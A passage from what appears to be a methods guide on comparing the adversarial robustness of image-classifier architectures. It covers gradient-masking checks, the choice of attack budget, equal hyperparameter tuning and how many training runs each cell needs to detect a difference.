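- A larger budget should fool the network on more images.
- Random changes should not find adversarial examples where a gradient attack finds none.

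Wu and colleagues applied these checks to five of their adversarially trained networks, the most robust one for each number of connections removed, from zero to four of the six. Only the network with four connections removed failed a check. At a budget of 3/255, its accuracy was 45.3% under PGD but 44.3% under Square Attack, which does not use gradients. They still concluded that gradient masking was not a problem, which is reasonable for a one-point gap. But researchers looking for a one-point difference between architectures could mistake such a failure for a real effect. Taking the lowest accuracy over several kinds of attack, as AutoAttack does, reduces this risk.

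### The smallest change that works

Comparing networks at a single budget can also mislead. The table shows how accurate two of those five networks are under PGD, the one with all its connections and the one with four removed.

| Budget | All connections | Four connections removed |
|---|---|---|
| 3/255 | 69.2% | 45.3% |
| 8/255 | 48.3% | 31.9% |
| 16/255 | 17.7% | 13.9% |
| 32/255 | 0.8% | 1.9% |

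The full network leads by 24 points at the smallest budget but is one point behind at the largest, where neither network has useful accuracy. Testing only at 32/255 would give the wrong order, and testing only at 16/255 would make the networks look similar. Accuracies that cluster near zero or stay close to clean accuracy suggest that the budget is unsuitable.

An experimenter who measures the smallest successful change for each image doesn't have to choose a single budget. The experimenter can then report the median size of these changes, and the size that is enough to fool the network on 90% of the images, in both MSE and ℓ2 length. These measurements also depend on how good the search is. If more steps or a smaller step size keep finding smaller changes, the search has stopped too early and the networks look more robust than they are.

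### Equal tuning

A shared training recipe can favour some networks over others, so the recipe should be tuned separately for each cell. Every cell should be tested with the same number of learning rates, weight decays and training lengths, and the settings chosen should be those that perform best under attack on images outside the test set.

Training length alone can change which architecture ranks as most robust. In *A Guide to Robust Generalization*, ConvNeXt-base came first overall after 50 epochs of fine-tuning. After 5 epochs, the top three were all medium-sized networks (a ConvNeXt-tiny, a ResNet50 and another version of ConvNeXt-tiny, in that order), and the best large network was sixth. A researcher who stopped there could have concluded that medium-sized networks were the most robust.

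Signs of unequal tuning include robust accuracy that is still rising when training ends in some cells, and a best learning rate that is the largest or smallest tried. The clearest sign is a robustness gap that closes when the less robust network gets more tuning. It would help to run each cell of the proposed test twice, once with a shared recipe, which keeps training fixed when the images change, and once with a recipe tuned for that cell.

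### How many runs

Two networks that differ only in their random starting weights can have different robust accuracies. If the standard deviation between such runs is s, and each cell has n runs, the difference between two cell averages has a standard error of s√(2/n). To have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference d at the usual 5% significance level, d must be about 2.8 times that standard error. Solving for n gives

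n ≈ 2 × 2.8² × (s/d)² ≈ 16 × (s/d)²

If runs vary by 1.5 points, detecting a difference of 1 point requires about 36 runs per cell. Detecting a difference of 3 points requires 4 runs per cell by this formula, though the true requirement is slightly higher with so few runs.

Detecting an interaction takes more runs, because it is a difference between two differences. To find out whether the loss from copying is 1 point larger on photographs than on digits, each of the four cells would need about 72 runs. An effect averaged over several cells takes fewer runs per cell. For example, averaging over six versions of the data can reduce the number from 36 to 6.

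If the ranking changes when the experimenter repeats the experiment with new starting weights, there were too few runs. Too few runs may also be the reason a difference is not statistically significant, so the experimenter should report a range of plausible values for the difference. With three runs per cell, as in the study by Wu and colleagues, an experiment is likely to detect a difference between two particular cells only if it is at least 2.3 standard deviations.

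The main test needs ten combinations of data and first layer, six for MNIST and four for CIFAR-10. CIFAR-10 needs four because the copied grey photographs also have to be tested with both kinds of starting kernels. Running each combination 36 times on each of three architectures requires 1,080 networks, which is three times as many as Kunhardt and colleagues trained but less than 2% of the number Wu and colleagues trained. Separate tuning and adversarial training would add to the total.
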